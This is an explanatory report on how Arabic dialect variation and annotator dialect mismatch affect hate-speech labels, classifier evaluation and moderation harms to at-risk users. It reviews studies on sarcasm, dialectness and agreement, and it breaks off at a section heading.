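# Annotation quality in multidialectal languages and its harms to at-risk users

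## Dialects, labelled data and the people at risk

Annotation means labelling text, for example as "hateful" or "benign", to train or test a computer program. Social media companies use such programs to find and remove posts that break their rules. Annotators can label text reliably only if they understand it. A multidialectal language has several markedly different varieties, so even a native speaker can miss the meaning of a post from another country. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in Arabic.

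### Arabic as a family of languages

More than 420 million people speak Arabic, and it is the dominant or official language of over twenty countries. Bergman and Diab (2022), in *Towards Responsible Natural Language Annotation for the Varieties of Arabic*, call it a family of languages and warn against likening it to English, whose British, American and Australian forms are closely related. They compare the mutual intelligibility of Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic to that of Spanish and Romanian. They prefer the word "variety" to "dialect" because "dialect" hides how little some speakers understand each other. Most other researchers use "dialect" with the same meaning.

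Arabic dialects differ in grammar as well as accent. Althobaiti (2020), in *Automatic Arabic Dialect Identification Systems for Written Texts*, notes that "I write" begins with *a-* in most dialects of the Arabian Peninsula and with *n-* in Moroccan, and that Cairenes, unlike most other Arabic speakers, put question words such as "where" at the end of the question.

Nearly every Arabic-speaking community also uses two forms of the language side by side, which linguists call diglossia. One is the local spoken variety. The other is Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), the formal language of schooling, international news and legal contracts, which nobody uses for everyday talk. Bergman and Diab liken it to Shakespearean English. A person's command of MSA depends on education, and they cite World Bank figures that put basic literacy in the region at 80% of adults and 75% of women. Developers of Arabic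 software have nonetheless tended to work with MSA, because the whole region shares it and more data exists for it than for any dialect. Social media users mostly write as they speak. In each of the ten countries where Bergman and Diab sampled Facebook posts, most of the content was in the national dialect.

Scholars commonly sort the spoken varieties into six broad groups:

| Group | Where people speak it |
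|---|---|
| Maghrebi | Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia, Libya, Western Sahara, Mauritania |
| Egyptian | Egypt, Sudan |
| Levantine | Syria, Lebanon, Jordan, Palestine |
| Iraqi | Iraq |
| Gulf | Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar, United Arab Emirates, Oman |
| Yemeni | Yemen |

The grouping is a convenience, and some of its boundaries are doubtful. Moroccans and Tunisians often cannot follow Algerian, although all three belong to the Maghrebi group, because Algerians have coined so many words from their own politics. Elsewhere the groups overlap. Keleg, Goldwater and Magdy (2025), in *Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP*, point out that no canonical grouping exists. They asked 33 people from 11 countries whether a speaker from their own country could have written each of 978 dialectal tweets. With the dialects grouped into five regions, 56% of the tweets were valid in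 more than one region and about 12% in all five. The further a tweet departed from MSA, the fewer dialects it tended to fit. A mildly colloquial post may therefore read naturally in many countries, while a strongly local one may confuse readers in neighbouring countries. Keleg and colleagues caution that a sentence valid in two dialects may still mean something different in each.

Spelling adds to the problem because MSA has fixed rules and the dialects have none, so people write by ear or borrow the standard spelling of a related word. *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (Abo Mokh, Lynn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a list of more than twenty spellings of one Egyptian word meaning "he does not say it". The most common had about 26,000 hits in a Google search in 2017, and the rarest had ten or fewer. Readers can understand all of them, but a program that matches strings of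 letters treats them as different words. Some spelling differences do change the meaning. For example, adding or omitting a small sign called the hamza can change "asked" to "leaked".

Many people also write dialect in Latin letters and numerals, which is called Arabizi. *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (2026) found that people fluent in Arabizi can often guess a sentence's dialect better from Arabizi than from Arabic script. Writers also switch between languages and varieties as they write, which linguists call code switching. One Algerian collection of comments about African refugees needed separate tags for Arabic, Arabizi, French and English.

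### False friends

A false friend is a word or phrase that looks the same in two varieties but means something different in each. Some are harmless. Bergman and Diab's first example, *zahry*, means "my luck" in Tunisian Arabic and "pink" in Levantine. Althobaiti gives *barrad*, which means "kettle" in Egyptian Arabic and "fridge" in Levantine.

Some differences between Arabic dialects matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether a post is abusive. *Zamel* is a common slur in Morocco but a type of singing in Yemen, where it has become popular during the war. Whole phrases can also differ in meaning. *Ya'tik al-'afiya* is a wish for good health in Levantine Arabic but means "go to hell" in Moroccan Arabic.

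False friends, words whose meanings differ between dialects, can cause labelling mistakes in either direction. A Moroccan annotator may label a Yemeni's post about a zamel performance as hateful, and a Yemeni annotator may take a Moroccan insult for a remark about music. Annotators can tell when they don't know a word, but they can easily miss a false friend because the word is familiar and the wrong reading often makes sense.

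False friends also occur between the dialects and MSA. Keleg and colleagues discuss *hadd*, which means "someone" in Egyptian Arabic and "limit" in MSA. An existing word list treated it as a sign of Egyptian dialect. But it also appeared, in its MSA sense, in a tweet about Tunisia's chances that had nothing Egyptian about it and that annotators judged valid in Algerian and Tunisian. So a program that tries to identify a post's dialect, perhaps to find a suitable annotator, can be misled by false friends just as a human reader can.

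### From a label to a removal

A labelled example is a text paired with a judgement about it, such as a tweet and the word "offensive", and a dataset is a collection of these pairs. *Toxic language detection* (Bensalem, Rosso and Zitouni, 2023) surveyed 49 Arabic datasets of abusive and hateful language. Most held between 1,000 and 50,000 examples, and the most common labelling scheme had two choices, toxic or not. In many of the projects, two or three annotators judged each text. When annotators disagree, researchers often keep only the majority label.

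Most of these datasets mixed several dialects. Yet when researchers picked a small group of annotators themselves, they usually required only that the annotators be native speakers of Arabic. Only 21 of the 49 works took any measure to keep the manual labels accurate. Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater (2024), in *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets*, likewise describe recruiting annotators without regard to their dialect as common practice.

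A classifier is a program that sorts texts into classes. During training, it adjusts its internal numbers to match the annotators' labels as closely as it can. For a new post, it produces a score, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely the post is to belong to a given class. Because the classifier learned that class from the annotators' labels, the score in effect predicts how they would have labelled the post.

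Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system removes content. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter treats both as spam, and with a threshold of 0.95 it catches only the first. Raising the threshold means the filter flags fewer legitimate emails but misses more spam. A threshold can avoid both kinds of error only if the scores separate the two classes completely, and mislabelled training data makes that harder.

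Content moderation works in a similar way. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system decides whether to delete it, show it to fewer people or send it to human reviewers. The reviewers' decisions are also labels, because they are used to train the models further, so a misreading can affect later posts as well as the one under review. According to Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023), Meta removed millions of posts and accounts a day, most of them automatically.

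Some models learn patterns from unlabelled text, and a developer can ask a large language model to apply a written rule without first showing it thousands of judged examples. Bergman and Diab point out that developers still need labelled data to find out where such systems fail. This remains true of newer technology. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes systems that cover the languages of 98% of people online, whereas the older ones covered about 80 languages. Before letting the new systems act, the company compares their decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. If those reviewers misread a dialect, the comparison will favour a model that makes the same mistake over one that reads the dialect correctly.

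### How researchers measure labels and classifiers

Inter-annotator agreement is how often annotators give the same item the same label. If two people label 100 posts and match on 80, their agreement is 80%. Some of those matches would have happened by luck, so researchers often report kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the chance agreement. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* uses the simplest case, in which each rater tosses a fair coin and chance agreement is 0.5. An observed agreement of 0.8 then gives a kappa of (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

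Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label is rare, as "hateful" usually is. Suppose two annotators each label 90 of 100 posts benign and 10 hateful, but never label the same post hateful. They still agree on 80 posts, all benign, so the raw agreement of 80% hides their complete disagreement about which posts are hateful. Chance agreement, usually calculated from how often each annotator uses each label, is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which gives a kappa of about −0.11.

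Annotators can agree on a label and still be wrong. Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater warn that annotators who only partly understand a sentence may all rely on the same recognisable word. If that word is a false friend, with a different meaning in their own dialects, they can all choose the same wrong label.

The false positive rate is the share of benign posts that a system flags as violating. If it flags 50 out of 1,000 benign posts, the rate is 5%. For people who have done nothing wrong, this is the most important figure, but it does not measure how much abuse the system misses.

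Macro-F1 accounts for both kinds of error. Researchers compute an F1 score from 0 to 1 for each class, which combines precision (the share of posts assigned to the class that belong there) with recall (the share of posts belonging to the class that the system found). They then average the class scores, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. An F1 of 0.9 on benign posts and 0.5 on hateful posts gives a macro-F1 of 0.7. Accuracy can be high even when a system is useless. A program that labels every post benign is 95% accurate on a test set where 95 of 100 posts are benign, but its macro-F1 is only about 0.49. Some researchers use a second formula for macro-F1. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) shows that this formula can give misleadingly high scores to heavily biased classifiers, and recommends the plain average of the class scores.

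The false positive rate and macro-F1 are both calculated on the assumption that the labels in the test set are correct, so neither can show that a label is wrong.

### At-risk users and the thesis

In *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine*, a review Meta commissioned from the advisory organisation BSR, Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen (2022) found both over-enforcement and under-enforcement in Meta's moderation during the crisis of May 2021. They define over-enforcement as mistakenly removing content or penalising accounts, and under-enforcement as failing to remove content that breaks the rules or to penalise the accounts responsible. They did not identify intentional bias but did find unintentional bias, and one practice they named was that Meta did too little to send Arabic posts to reviewers who knew the dialect or region. Meta (2025) says it launched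 a system for doing so in November 2024.

At-risk users are people whom a moderation error can harm unusually badly, such as journalists, activists, members of persecuted minorities and people living in conflict zones. A reporter who loses an account during a bombardment loses a way of telling others what is happening, and perhaps the only way of reaching them. Bensalem and colleagues mention complaints that platforms' algorithms had wrongly removed the posts or accounts of journalists and rights defenders. Failing to remove a post can be just as serious when it threatens someone whose attackers live nearby.

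In *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022), the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions, considered an Instagram post from an account about queer Arab culture. The post listed words that people use against effeminate men, including *zamel*, and its caption explained in Arabic and English that the author wanted to reclaim them. Three moderators, all fluent in Arabic, judged it to be hate speech, missing an exception in the rules for people who reclaim a slur or condemn its use. The Board called the removal a clear error and observed that, for LGBT people in countries that punish their expression, social media is often one of the few places where they can speak freely. The case is good evidence of who suffers from moderation errors, but nothing in the ruling shows that anyone misread a dialect, so it is poor evidence about labels.

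The claim to be tested is that poor annotation can compound harm to people already at risk. Bergman and Diab, who both worked at Meta at the time, made it in a position paper that drew on a comparison of Morocco-based annotators with native experts from ten countries. They argue that classifiers trained on mislabelled data can repeat the mistakes at scale, and that testing a model on such data can hide its faults. They expect the consequences to be worst for poor and vulnerable groups in the Middle East and North Africa, where conflict is widespread and violent groups or authoritarian governments can turn technology against people.

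Bergman and Diab measured the labels but did not trace a wrong label to a removed post or an injured person, so the word "can" in the thesis is an important qualification. For the claim to hold in practice, annotators must misread unfamiliar dialects often enough to matter, classifiers must reproduce the misreadings, tests must fail to expose them, and the resulting decisions must affect the people least able to bear the consequences. Any given wrongful removal may also have other causes that better labels would do little to fix. The rule itself may be too broad, or a moderator may misapply it, as in the *zamel* case. Allison-Hope and colleagues mention efforts to comply with United States law as another source of unequal effects.

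Bergman and Diab extend their guidance to other languages with strong internal variation, such as Chinese, Indonesian/Malay and German. They expect each language to present its own difficulties, and their data cover only Arabic.

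## What happens when annotators label a dialect they do not speak

Three studies test whether Arabic speakers mislabel dialects other than their own. Bergman and Diab compared annotators in Morocco with experts from ten countries. Abu Farha and Magdy (2022), in *The Effect of Arabic Dialect Familiarity on Data Annotation*, tested how well speakers of four dialects recognised sarcasm. Keleg and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of the same problem in 15 existing datasets. All three teams advise sending dialectal texts to native speakers of the dialect. There is good evidence that dialect affects labels, but much less evidence of how large the effect is or how much of it comes from misunderstanding.

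### Moroccan annotators and posts from ten countries

Bergman and Diab took about 3,000 Arabic-script Facebook items from each of ten countries: Algeria, Egypt, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, Morocco, Saudi Arabia, Sudan, Syria and Yemen. The items came from a dataset for testing hate speech classifiers.

Bergman and Diab compared existing labels from annotators living in Morocco with those of "country experts", people with native fluency in a country's variety of Arabic and proven knowledge of its context. The experts first identified the variety and country of each item, so the researchers could discard anything that was not Arabic from the right country. The experts then followed written guidelines to mark each remaining item "delete" if it was hateful or "ignore" if it was benign.

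If the experts' labels are taken as correct, the annotators in Morocco were most accurate on Moroccan content, at 87%. Bergman and Diab give no accuracy figures for content from the other nine countries, so the size of the drop is unknown. Accuracy on that content could have been 86% or 60%, for example.

The annotators in Morocco were also more willing to leave borderline posts up when the posts were Moroccan.

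### How to measure leniency

Bakalar, Barreto, Bergman and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness On The Ground*, argue against assessing annotators by comparing their false positive rates, the share of benign posts they wrongly delete, across countries. A country's rate depends partly on how many obviously harmless posts people there write, such as "Happy birthday!", because annotators label these correctly and each one lowers the rate. Annotators could therefore treat borderline posts from two countries identically and still have different false positive rates.

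Bergman and Diab used the alternative that Bakalar and colleagues propose, signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1940s and 1950s to model decisions under uncertainty. The theory assumes that an annotator forms an overall impression, or signal, of how hateful a post seems and deletes the post if the signal exceeds a personal cut-off, $t$. Signals follow bell curves of equal width, centred on 0 for benign posts and on $d'$ for hateful ones. The larger $d'$ is, the more easily the annotator can tell the two kinds of post apart.

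Researchers cannot observe the signals, but they can work out $t$ and $d'$ from the annotator's error rates:

$$t = \Phi^{-1}(1 - \text{FPR}), \qquad d' = t - \Phi^{-1}(\text{FNR})$$

FPR is the false positive rate, and FNR is the share of hateful posts that the annotator leaves up. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The last step is to calculate the implied threshold, $p$, which is the probability that a post exactly at the cut-off really is hateful. If $\phi$ is the share of all posts that are hateful, then

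$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-\phi}{\phi}\, e^{-td' + d'^2/2}}$$

Suppose that 20% of posts are hateful, and that annotators delete 10% of the harmless posts and miss 30% of the hateful ones. Then $t$ is about 1.28, $d'$ is about 1.81 and the implied threshold is about 0.33, which means these annotators delete a post once it has a one-in-three chance of being hateful. That policy would make sense for someone who thought missing a hateful post was twice as bad as deleting a harmless one. A more lenient annotator would have a higher implied threshold.

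By this measure, the annotators in Morocco were significantly more lenient towards Moroccan content than towards content from every other country except Saudi Arabia.

### Misreading, strictness or easier posts

Bergman and Diab suggest two explanations. Annotators who understand a post well are more likely to notice the sarcasm or idiom that makes it harmless. They may also give people from their own community the benefit of the doubt while judging outsiders more strictly. Bergman and Diab accept that leniency alone could be a reason to stop people reviewing their own dialect. But because accuracy was also highest on Moroccan content, they conclude that the annotators either misunderstood the other varieties or were too strict with outsiders.

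Signal detection theory cannot show whether annotators are applying a stricter standard or misunderstanding the dialect. In the example above, suppose the annotators keep the same standards but misread a further 10% of the benign posts as hateful, perhaps because of false friends. Their false positive rate rises to 20%, and the implied threshold falls from 0.33 to about 0.24. They now look stricter, although they have only misunderstood some posts. Bakalar and colleagues similarly acknowledge that when $d'$ is low, they cannot easily tell whether the posts are hard to judge or the annotators are making avoidable mistakes.

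A company's remedy should depend on whether annotators mislabel posts because they misread the dialect or because they are harsh towards outsiders. Giving annotators posts in a dialect they understand would reduce misreading, but it might not make them less harsh.

Moroccan posts may also have been easier to judge. The Moroccan experts agreed with each other on 92% of items, while the Egyptian experts agreed on only 64%. If these are raw percentages, the Egyptian figure is not far above the 50% expected from two coin tosses. When native experts disagree this often, an outsider who disagrees with one of them has not necessarily misunderstood the post. On Moroccan posts, the annotators' 87% accuracy was close to the experts' 92% agreement. A fairer test would compare that five-point gap with the gap in each of the other countries, but this requires the missing accuracy figures. Bergman and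 Diab leave the differences in expert agreement to future research.

Some of the disagreement may also have been about values. While building two Arabic hate speech datasets, Zaghouani found that speakers from different countries often genuinely disagreed about what was offensive (*Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up*, 2026).

The Saudi exception is weak evidence because the dataset was small. The experts judged 74% of the Arabic items collected from Saudi Arabia not to be Saudi, which Bergman and Diab think could be due to migration into the country. Removing those items left about 350, judging by Bergman and Diab's statement that 91 items made up 26% of the remaining dataset. With so few items, a real difference in leniency could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

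The annotators in Morocco may also have understood the Saudi posts better because 31% of those posts were in MSA. That would support the misunderstanding explanation, but the Algerian posts are evidence against it, since 27% of them were in MSA and the annotators were still significantly stricter with them than with Moroccan posts.

The study's main weakness is that it had only one group of outside annotators. If Egyptians had also labelled the Moroccan posts and made more mistakes than the Moroccans, easy posts could not have explained the results.

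### Sarcasm across the dialects

Abu Farha and Magdy had speakers of several dialects label texts from the same collection for sarcasm, which they chose because it is subjective and depends heavily on cultural references. Moderators face the same difficulty when an apparent insult is really a joke.

The collection was a public test set of 1,400 sentences, 200 of them sarcastic. Abu Farha and Magdy say that each sentence's author supplied its dialect and sarcasm labels, which makes the labels unusually trustworthy, since authors know what they meant. They then hired 22 native Arabic speakers through Appen, a crowdsourcing platform that pays people for small tasks, and collected five new labels for each sentence. The annotators first had to answer a set of clear-cut test questions correctly. They also gave their gender, native dialect and any other dialects they knew.

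The table shows how well each group identified the sarcastic sentences, as an F1 score for the sarcastic class. The number of annotators in each group is in brackets.

| Variety of the text | Sarcastic sentences | Egyptian speakers (11) | Levantine speakers (6) | Maghrebi speakers (4) | Gulf speaker (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 131 of 520 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Levantine | 22 of 168 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
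| Maghrebi | 21 of 54 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Gulf | 10 of 176 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| MSA | 16 of 482 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.42 |

Abu Farha and Magdy observe that annotators generally did best on Egyptian texts or on texts in their own dialect. This compares scores within a column, which is misleading because some dialects had a much larger share of sarcastic sentences than others, and F1 tends to be higher when sarcasm is common. An annotator who catches 80% of sarcastic sentences in every dialect and wrongly flags 10% of non-sarcastic ones would have an F1 of 0.82 on the Maghrebi texts and 0.46 on the Gulf texts.

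Comparing scores within a row avoids most of this problem, and native speakers have no clear lead in any dialect when compared this way. Levantine speakers scored higher than Egyptians on Egyptian texts and tied with Maghrebi speakers on Maghrebi texts. Egyptians scored slightly higher than Levantine speakers on Levantine texts.

The Gulf texts show the clearest sign of a dialect barrier. The Egyptian and Maghrebi speakers scored 0.27 and 0.22 on them, far below the Gulf speaker's 0.40. The Levantine speakers did as well as the Gulf speaker, which fits the overlap between the two dialects. A 2025 study of dialect boundaries by Keleg and colleagues found 46 tweets that were valid in both the Gulf and the Levant but nowhere else. Still, the Gulf score comes from one speaker's 62 labels, and only ten of the Gulf texts were sarcastic.

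Much of the difficulty probably lies in sarcasm itself. Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, collected English tweets labelled for sarcasm by the people who wrote them, and asked other people to label the same tweets. The second group matched the writers' labels with an F-score of only 0.616. Across all the Arabic texts, the groups' scores ranged from 0.48 for Maghrebi speakers to 0.58 for Levantine speakers. The two collections had similar proportions of sarcastic sentences, but the annotator groups differed in too many other ways for a precise comparison.

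The correct answers are also in some doubt. Keleg and colleagues later analysed the same collection and described its 1,200 non-sarcastic sentences as tweets from an older dataset, with only the 200 sarcastic ones coming from authors recruited for the purpose. Magdy worked on both papers. If the later description is right, the "not sarcastic" labels may not have come from the tweets' authors.

### Familiarity, recognition and gender

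Abu Farha and Magdy found that people did not consistently score higher on dialects they said they knew, although they should if dialect knowledge is what matters. In seven cases, some speakers of a dialect claimed to know another variety and others did not. Those who claimed to know it scored higher in two cases, lower in four and the same in one. For example, Maghrebi speakers who said they knew the Gulf dialect scored 0.46 on Gulf texts, compared with 0.17 for those who did not. On Levantine texts, those who claimed to know the dialect scored 0.29, and the others scored 0.41.

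Abu Farha and Magdy suspect that some annotators guessed or underestimated what they knew. The groups were also tiny, but the results suggest that asking annotators which dialects they understand is a poor way to choose them. Bergman and Diab give a similar warning about Egyptian. Many Arabs know it from films, television and other media, and can follow it fairly well but still miss local expressions. In Abu Farha and Magdy's study, 21 of the 22 annotators listed Egyptian among the dialects they knew.

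The annotators also had trouble telling which dialect they were reading. Egyptian speakers recognised 88% of Egyptian texts, but labelled more than half of the texts in every other variety, including MSA, as Egyptian. Levantine speakers recognised only 29% of Levantine texts and mistook 40% of them for Gulf Arabic. Some of these answers may have been reasonable, because many sentences are natural in several dialects. But an Egyptian speaker who mistakes a Gulf post for Egyptian has no reason to skip it or ask for help.

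Annotators usually detected sarcasm better when they recognised the dialect. On Egyptian texts, Egyptian speakers scored 0.63 when they identified the dialect correctly and 0.33 when they did not. Maghrebi speakers scored 0.96 and 0.18 on Maghrebi texts, although these scores come from only 43 labels. This is the study's best evidence that understanding matters, because it compares the same group of speakers on the same variety. It isn't conclusive, since a sentence with obvious clues might be easier both to place and to interpret. There were also exceptions, such as Egyptian speakers detecting sarcasm in Gulf texts better when they got the dialect wrong.

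Women scored higher than men on all four dialects, with the largest gaps on Maghrebi texts (0.73 against 0.60) and Gulf texts (0.38 against 0.27). Men scored slightly higher on MSA. The sample had seven women and 15 men, and Abu Farha and Magdy do not explain the differences. They also do not break the results down by both gender and native dialect, so the women's higher scores could partly reflect which dialects they spoke.

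The native speaker's advantage probably also depends on the task. For *SHAMS* (2026), a collection of Levantine speech, native Palestinian speakers added pronunciation marks to written Arabic while listening to recordings. Their agreement was only slightly higher on Palestinian speech (kappa 0.911) than on Jordanian, Lebanese and Syrian speech (0.883). These dialects are closely related, and the annotators could hear how each word sounded. Someone who labels a written post for hatefulness has to work out much more of the meaning themselves.

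### Agreement falls as texts become more dialectal

Ideally, researchers would estimate how common such problems are using the native dialects of everyone who labelled existing datasets, but this information is rarely available. Keleg and colleagues looked at the texts instead, reasoning that if random assignment gives strongly dialectal sentences to people who cannot fully follow them, annotators should agree less often as texts become more dialectal.

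*ALDi* (Keleg, Goldwater and Magdy, 2023) defines the Arabic Level of Dialectness as the extent to which a sentence diverges from Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). It gives four ways of writing "the man cheered us" as an example. The MSA version is *as'adana al-rajul*. A slightly Egyptian version, *al-ragil as'adna*, changes the word order and the form of "man". The next, *al-ragil basatna*, uses a more colloquial verb that Levantine speakers also use. The most dialectal, *al-ragil shahyasna*, uses an Egyptian verb that shares no root with the MSA one.

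The scores come from human ratings. An earlier project had collected readers' comments from Egyptian, Jordanian and Saudi newspaper websites and asked three people to rate each one. Keleg and colleagues converted the ratings into numbers, with 0 for MSA, 1/3 for a little dialect, 2/3 for a mixture and 1 for mostly dialect, and took the average:

$$\text{ALDi} = \frac{r_1 + r_2 + r_3}{3}$$

One Egyptian comment about improving schools received two ratings of "little" (1/3 each) and one of "mostly" (1), so its score was the average, about 0.56. The dataset has 127,835 sentences, and agreement between the raters was moderate, with a kappa of 0.44. Keleg and colleagues used the ratings to train a language model that estimates the score of any new sentence.

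The score partly depends on who rates the tweet. In the 2025 study, Keleg and colleagues compared ratings of the same tweets by people from different regions, using only tweets valid in both regions' dialects. Raters from the Maghreb scored tweets 0.13 lower on average than Levantine raters and 0.14 lower than raters from the Gulf and Yemen. More dialectal tweets tended to be valid in fewer countries (a correlation of −0.52, compared with −0.28 for tweet length), so a randomly chosen annotator is less likely to be a native speaker of the dialect when the score is high.

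For their 2024 study of agreement, Keleg and colleagues inspected 151 datasets and obtained suitable labels for 15. The original researchers had assigned the texts in these 15 datasets at random to speakers of different dialects. Keleg and colleagues sorted the texts into ten bands by ALDi score and calculated how often all of a text's annotators had chosen the same label in each band.

In three of the datasets, annotators identified the dialect itself, and agreement was high for the most dialectal texts, which contain more clues to their origin. The other 12 covered offensive language, sarcasm, sentiment, stance towards a topic and the purpose of a tweet. In eight of these, full agreement fell significantly as dialectness rose, often by a large margin. A second statistical method that did not use bands identified the same eight datasets.

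The eight datasets are not fully independent, because Keleg and colleagues count each labelling task as a separate dataset, and the eight come from only five collections of texts. One of the eight consists of the sarcasm labels that Abu Farha and Magdy gathered from their 22 annotators. More importantly for content moderation, the eight include only one of the three offensive language datasets, a set of YouTube comments labelled by an Iraqi, an Egyptian and a Libyan. The other two, made up of deleted comments from Al Jazeera's website and responses to news on several platforms, did not show the same strong overall decline.

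The decline may also have other causes. Strongly dialectal texts tend to be more personal, which may make them harder to judge even for native speakers. The mix of labels matters too, because Keleg and colleagues did not correct for chance agreement. Three annotators who label texts at random, each calling 95% of them benign, will all agree 86% of the time. If they call 70% benign, that falls to 37%. Agreement could therefore fall simply because dialectal texts contain more sarcasm or strong feeling. Keleg and colleagues did not know the annotators' dialects and call for relabeling the datasets in a controlled experiment.

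### Cue words and benign posts

When Keleg and colleagues split each dataset by majority label, they found the decline most consistently among texts that annotators had judged non-offensive, non-sarcastic or neutral. Of their results, this one matters most for people who write harmless posts in a strong dialect.

A single cue word may often be enough to identify an offensive text. One YouTube comment had an ALDi score of 0.98 but contained an MSA insult meaning "you insect". All three annotators labelled it as hate speech, which they could have done without understanding the rest. To be sure that a comment is benign, an annotator has to understand all of it, since any unfamiliar part could contain an insult. Cue words do not always produce agreement, however. In another dataset, one of three annotators labelled a comment positive even though it contained the words "I found him disgusting".

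High agreement on offensive texts does not mean the labels are right. Keleg and colleagues sorted the texts by the annotators' majority vote, so a harmless post that two of the three annotators misread as offensive would appear among the offensive texts. If all three misread it that way, it would count as full agreement.

Agreement cannot reveal such errors. If three annotators independently choose between two labels and each is right 90% of the time, all three will agree on 73% of posts (0.9³ + 0.1³). They will agree just as often if each is wrong 90% of the time. Annotators are unlikely to be wrong that often in general, but they could be on posts containing a false friend such as *zamel*.

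Checking only the disputed labels would not catch errors that all the annotators share. In *Emojis as Anchors to Detect Arabic Offensive Language and Hate Speech*, Mubarak, Hassan and Chowdhury (2022) had three people judge whether each of 12,698 tweets was offensive, and all three agreed on 65% of them. They then hired a linguist familiar with different dialects to check the tweets on which the annotators disagreed, which changed 18% of the majority labels. The linguist was not asked to check the unanimous labels, so any misreading shared by all three annotators would have stayed in the dataset.

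### Who posts and who labels

Random assignment would do less damage if the annotators came from the same places as the posts, but Mubarak and colleagues warned that they often did not. Gulf countries dominated Arabic Twitter, while about 30% of the Arab annotators on Appen were Egyptian and almost three-quarters were men. The researchers expected this to cause some wrong labels, particularly for tweets in dialects the annotators did not understand.

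These figures come from studies in 2014 and 2016, so the proportions may have changed. But Abu Farha and Magdy recruited a similar group on the same platform for their 2022 study. Half of their annotators were Egyptian, only one spoke a Gulf dialect and 15 of the 22 were men. A platform with this mix will often give Gulf posts to Egyptians, who scored just 0.27 on Gulf sarcasm.

Entrance tests may not solve the problem. Mubarak and colleagues' annotators had to answer at least 80% of 200 hidden test questions correctly, which should exclude people who are careless or answer at random. But if one dialect made up only a small part of the test, someone could get most of the questions in that dialect wrong and still pass.

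Annotators are also much harder to recruit for some dialects than for others. Keleg and colleagues point out that native speakers may be difficult to find in countries where living conditions are hard. Posts from those countries are then more likely to go to annotators from elsewhere.

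## When native speakers disagree: error or judgement

Native speakers of a dialect often disagree about whether a post in that dialect is abusive. Some of them have made mistakes, which a company can correct through training or by changing who does the work. Others have a different standard for what counts as abuse, and understanding the post better would not change their minds.

### Three meanings of "mislabelled"

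When a label looks wrong, the annotator may have misread the text, misapplied the rule or made a defensible judgement that other people do not share.

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, recorded a clear misreading. They asked four annotators to decide whether one English sentence followed from another. One concluded that newspaper preprints could cost as much as $5, explaining that the text gave the price as 5 dollars, when it actually gave it as 5 or 6 cents.

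The moderators who removed the Instagram post about reclaiming *zamel* and similar words appear to have misapplied a rule, since they missed its exception for reclaimed slurs.

*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) describes a Saudi YouTube comment that said a wife's duty was obedience and raising the children. Two of three Saudi annotators labelled it sexist and one did not. Their disagreement is a matter of judgement, because the comment is easy to understand and people can reasonably differ over whether a statement of traditional duty demeans women.

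When native speakers disagree, their labels alone do not show whether someone misread the text or they judged it differently. For *ParsHate* (2026), three Persian speakers who had each lived in Iran for over twenty years labelled tweets for hate. Among tweets that expressed hate indirectly, they disagreed most about those that relied on cultural or historical references (kappa 0.43, against 0.55 for sarcasm or figurative language). An annotator could label such a tweet "not hateful" because they missed the reference, which is an error, or because they recognised it but found it mild, which is a judgement.

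One way to tell error from judgement is to ask annotators to explain their labels and review them later. Weber-Genzel and colleagues did this for 500 pairs of sentences, with at least a month between rounds. In the second round, the annotators saw everyone's explanations without names and marked which ones made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error if the people who gave it rejected all their own explanations for it. By this test, 188 of the 500 pairs had at least one error, although the researchers had chosen pairs that were likely to cause disagreement. Removing the explanations that their own writers rejected raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa. The remaining disagreement is more likely to be genuine. Like agreement scores, this method would still miss a false friend that misled every annotator.

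Misapplied rules are easier to spot if annotators record which rule they used, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) recommends. A reviewer can then see, for example, that an annotator applied a ban on slurs to a post condemning a slur.

Changing the instructions can also show how much disagreement comes from annotators' standards. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and gave each group the same 200 tweets. The group asked for personal opinions about which tweets were hateful had a kappa of 0.20. The group given a short definition of hate speech had a kappa of 0.15, and the group given detailed guidelines reached 0.78. Because the groups were random, the people giving their opinions probably understood the tweets about as well as those with guidelines, so most of their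 disagreement must have been about what counts as hateful.

All these causes can occur in one dataset. In Schouten, Markov and Vossen's *ToxiREX* (2026), three expert annotators reviewed their own disagreements over 47 English Reddit comments. They had originally agreed on what type of claim a comment implied for 38% of the comments. They attributed their disagreement to error for 11% and to differences of perspective for 15%. For another 23%, they accepted that their different answers were all correct, and for the remaining 13%, they could not reconcile their readings. The researchers did not repeat this exercise for the dataset's Arabic comments, which were labelled by people from Morocco, Egypt and Jordan.

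### Disagreement within a dialect

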